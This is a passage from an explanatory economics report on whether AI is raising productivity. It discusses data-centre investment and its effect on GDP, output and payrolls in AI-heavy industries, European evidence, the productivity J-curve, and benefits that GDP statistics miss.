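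to productivity growth over the year. The Economist got the same range and called it almost certainly too generous, because it assumes that workers put all the time they save to good use. At the other extreme, Imas cites the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, which put AI's contribution to TFP growth in 2025 at 0.01 points. Acemoglu's forecast of about 0.07 points a year lies between them.

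### Building data centres and using AI

AI also affects GDP through companies' spending on it, and this effect is easier to see. Spending on data centres and their computers has reached about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of American GDP, more than the telecoms boom of the late 1990s reached. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* reports a projection that this spending will average 3.63% of GDP from 2025 to 2032.

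In September 2025 Furman calculated that US GDP would have grown at an annual rate of only 0.1% in the first half of that year without investment in data centres and related technology (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*). The calculation only subtracts one kind of spending from the total. It doesn't show how the economy would have performed without the boom, although many readers took it to mean that AI was keeping the economy alive. Without the boom, the country would have imported fewer computers, and lower interest rates might have encouraged other investment.

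Imports matter because GDP counts only what a country produces:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

If a company buys a $100 server and $75 of it comes from abroad, investment rises by $100, imports rise by $75 and GDP rises by $25. Furman later used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate how much data-centre spending had raised GDP. By the third quarter of 2026, this spending was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, and he assumed that three quarters of it went on imports. GDP was therefore only about 0.3% higher than it would have been without the extra spending. Share prices have also risen with the AI boom, which makes households richer and more willing to spend. Including this effect raises the estimate to about 0.6%.

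Some other spending has been displaced. Private investment outside data centres, computers and communications equipment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%, and spending on building factories fell 22% in a year. But Furman acknowledges in *What If?* that the estimate of 0.6% could be too low, because the model tends to give small responses to any change.

All of this 0.6% comes from extra demand, as it would in a shipbuilding boom, and not from anyone using AI to work better. The boost could reverse: in the model, growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second if the AI building boom ended and the gains in share prices disappeared. People who cite strong GDP growth as proof that AI is making workers more productive are often citing the effect of this spending.

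### Rising output, shrinking payrolls

Productivity gains from AI should appear first in the industries that use it most. Eric Basmajian of the research firm EPB Research grouped information, professional services and finance as three such industries. Their output per worker has grown about 5% a year since the end of 2022, compared with a trend of 2.2% from 2005 to 2022. In the rest of the private economy, growth rose only from 0.9% to 1.4%, according to Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026).

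The three industries produce about a quarter of private output, so their extra 2.8 points a year add roughly 0.7 points to productivity growth in the whole private economy. The other industries' extra half point adds about 0.4. Even if AI caused all of the speed-up in the three industries, its direct effect on the whole private economy would be about 0.7 points a year.

The information industry, which includes software publishing, telecoms and data processing, shows the pattern most clearly. Its output rose 35% between late 2022 and the second quarter of 2026 while its payrolls shrank 10%, so output per job rose by half. FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) puts growth in output per worker over the last year of that period at 13.7%, compared with 2.17% for the whole economy. But the industry was already growing long before ChatGPT, by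 an average of about 7.7% a year since 2010, and it employs only 1.8% of workers. It also includes data centres, which produce a lot with very few staff, so some of the rise probably comes from machines bought in the investment boom.

One explanation for the shrinking payrolls is that companies are correcting their pandemic over-hiring, a process that began in 2022, when AI tools were still weak. Stephen Brown of the forecasting firm Capital Economics concludes that AI is making a large contribution, because the cuts have continued even while these industries boomed, Ma reported, and his argument gets stronger the longer the cuts last.

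In an October 26 client note, Goldman Sachs economists found that service and other non-manufacturing industries that rely more on AI had weaker employment growth and higher unemployment. In an earlier note, the bank estimated that the most exposed industries lost only about 10,000 jobs over three months, roughly as many as AI-related construction added, according to *Human Resources Director*.

### Outside the United States

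John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times found little sign of the American productivity pickup in Britain, Canada or continental Europe, Human Resources Director reported. Firms there can buy the same chatbots and coding agents, so if these tools were the main cause, those countries should have had at least a small pickup too. American firms may be further ahead in using AI, but the difference fits better with causes particular to the United States, such as its large technology industry and its pandemic hiring boom.

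European firms that adopted AI seem to have become more productive. Iñaki Aldasoro and co-authors studied more than 12,000 firms in the European Union from 2019 to 2024 and estimated that adoption raised labour productivity by 4%, with no loss of jobs in the short run. Because better firms adopt AI sooner, they matched European firms with similar American ones to isolate its effect. Each extra percentage point of investment spent on staff training was associated with a further gain of 5.9 points, according to Imas.

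A gain of that size would still be hard to see in national statistics. If adopters produce 40% of output, a 4% gain for them adds 1.6% to total output, or about 0.3 percentage points a year over five years. The study's period also begins three years before ChatGPT, so much of the AI it covers was probably older software for tasks such as forecasting and spotting faults.

### The Solow paradox and the J-curve

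Economists call the delay between the spread of computers and the rise in productivity the Solow paradox, after Robert Solow's 1987 remark. American productivity grew only about 1.5% a year from 1987 to 1995, although personal computers were already common in offices. Electricity had followed a similar pattern. Factories that replaced a steam engine with an electric motor became only a little more efficient, and the large gains came decades later, when owners redesigned their buildings around electric power. When computers raised productivity in the 1990s, much of the gain came from retailers, who used them to reorganise deliveries and stock.

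Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson proposed a theory of this delay, the productivity J-curve. A firm that adopts a major new technology has to train people, redesign its work and find out what the technology can do. This takes time and money and builds something valuable that statisticians don't count as output. Measured productivity therefore dips at first and rises later, when the firm uses what it has learned.

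A hypothetical firm's staff work 100 hours a week and produce 100 units. For two years they spend 10 of those hours learning to use AI and reorganising their work. In the fourth year they return to full production and make 15% more per hour.

| Year | Hours on products | Hours on learning | Measured output per hour | Output per hour, counting the learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
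| 2 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 1.15 | 1.15 |

Official figures would record a fall of 10% in the second year and a rise of 28% in the fourth (1.15 ÷ 0.90), although the firm's true productivity rose by 15% without ever falling. Measured productivity is too low while firms are learning and grows too fast afterwards. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimated that counting this hidden investment in software and computer hardware would put the level of American TFP 15.9% above the official one, as Imas notes. That gap built up over decades, and over thirty years it would come to about half a percentage point a year.

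Supporters of the theory can use it to explain any result, attributing weak figures to the investment phase and strong ones to the harvest phase. They therefore need to say in advance what they expect to find.

Time spent learning to use AI can hide productivity growth only if its share of working hours keeps rising. A constant share lowers the level of measured productivity but not its growth rate. To hide one point of growth a year for three years, firms would have to move another 1% of all working hours into learning each year. By the third year, the average worker would spend 3% of the week on it, or about 1.2 hours out of 40. In mid-2025, Americans used generative AI in 5.7% of their working hours, about 2.3 hours a week, so learning would have to equal about half of all the time they spent with the tools. If time-use surveys find much less learning than that, it can't explain weak growth.

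The firms that retrained and reorganised first should also pull ahead first. The European result on training fits this. If firms that adopted AI in 2023 and redesigned their work around it have not pulled ahead of other firms by the end of the decade, the theory probably does not hold for AI.

Brynjolfsson's claim that the harvest had begun is easier to test because he gave it a date. A harvest should bring faster growth in TFP, and output should speed up as it did after 1995. By the first quarter of 2026, the San Francisco measure of TFP had hardly grown, which counts against his February claim but doesn't rule out a later harvest. The 4.9% growth in output per hour in the third quarter is more encouraging because it came from higher output, with hours unchanged, but one quarter is far too little to judge by.

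### What GDP misses

Productivity statistics may never capture some of AI's benefits. RAND explains that a free chatbot's answer can lower GDP if it replaces something people used to pay for, and that GDP also largely leaves out other free services, such as search engines and social media.

Quality improvements are a second problem. Suppose a firm pays $100 for an accounting program one year and $110 the next, when the new version adds AI features worth $15 to the firm. If statisticians treat the whole $10 as inflation, they record no growth. If they allow for the new features, the firm has bought the equivalent of $115 of the old program, so output has grown 15% and the price has fallen by about 4%. This matters now because software prices have risen, and Carollo and colleagues think new AI features may be part of the reason.

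Nobody sells the software that firms write for themselves, so statisticians value it at what it cost to make, which is mostly programmers' pay. If a team with coding agents writes twice as much useful software for the same pay, the recorded value of its work doesn't change. Statisticians value many government services in the same way, so an office that answers twice as many letters with the same staff may appear no more productive. National productivity statistics therefore miss some of the gains from AI in routine writing and code.

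These gaps existed before AI, however. Search engines were already free in 2010 and software was already improving, so the gaps can hide an acceleration only if they have grown. Software is about 2% of GDP. If statisticians understated its growth by ten percentage points more than before, they would miss 0.2 points of GDP growth a year. The value that Americans got from generative AI without paying for it was about 0.3% of GDP in 2024. If it had tripled by 2026, it would add another 0.3 points a year. Together, these generous guesses would raise productivity growth from 2.4% to about 2.9%. That is close to the official rate during the computer boom, and that rate also excluded the value of free websites.
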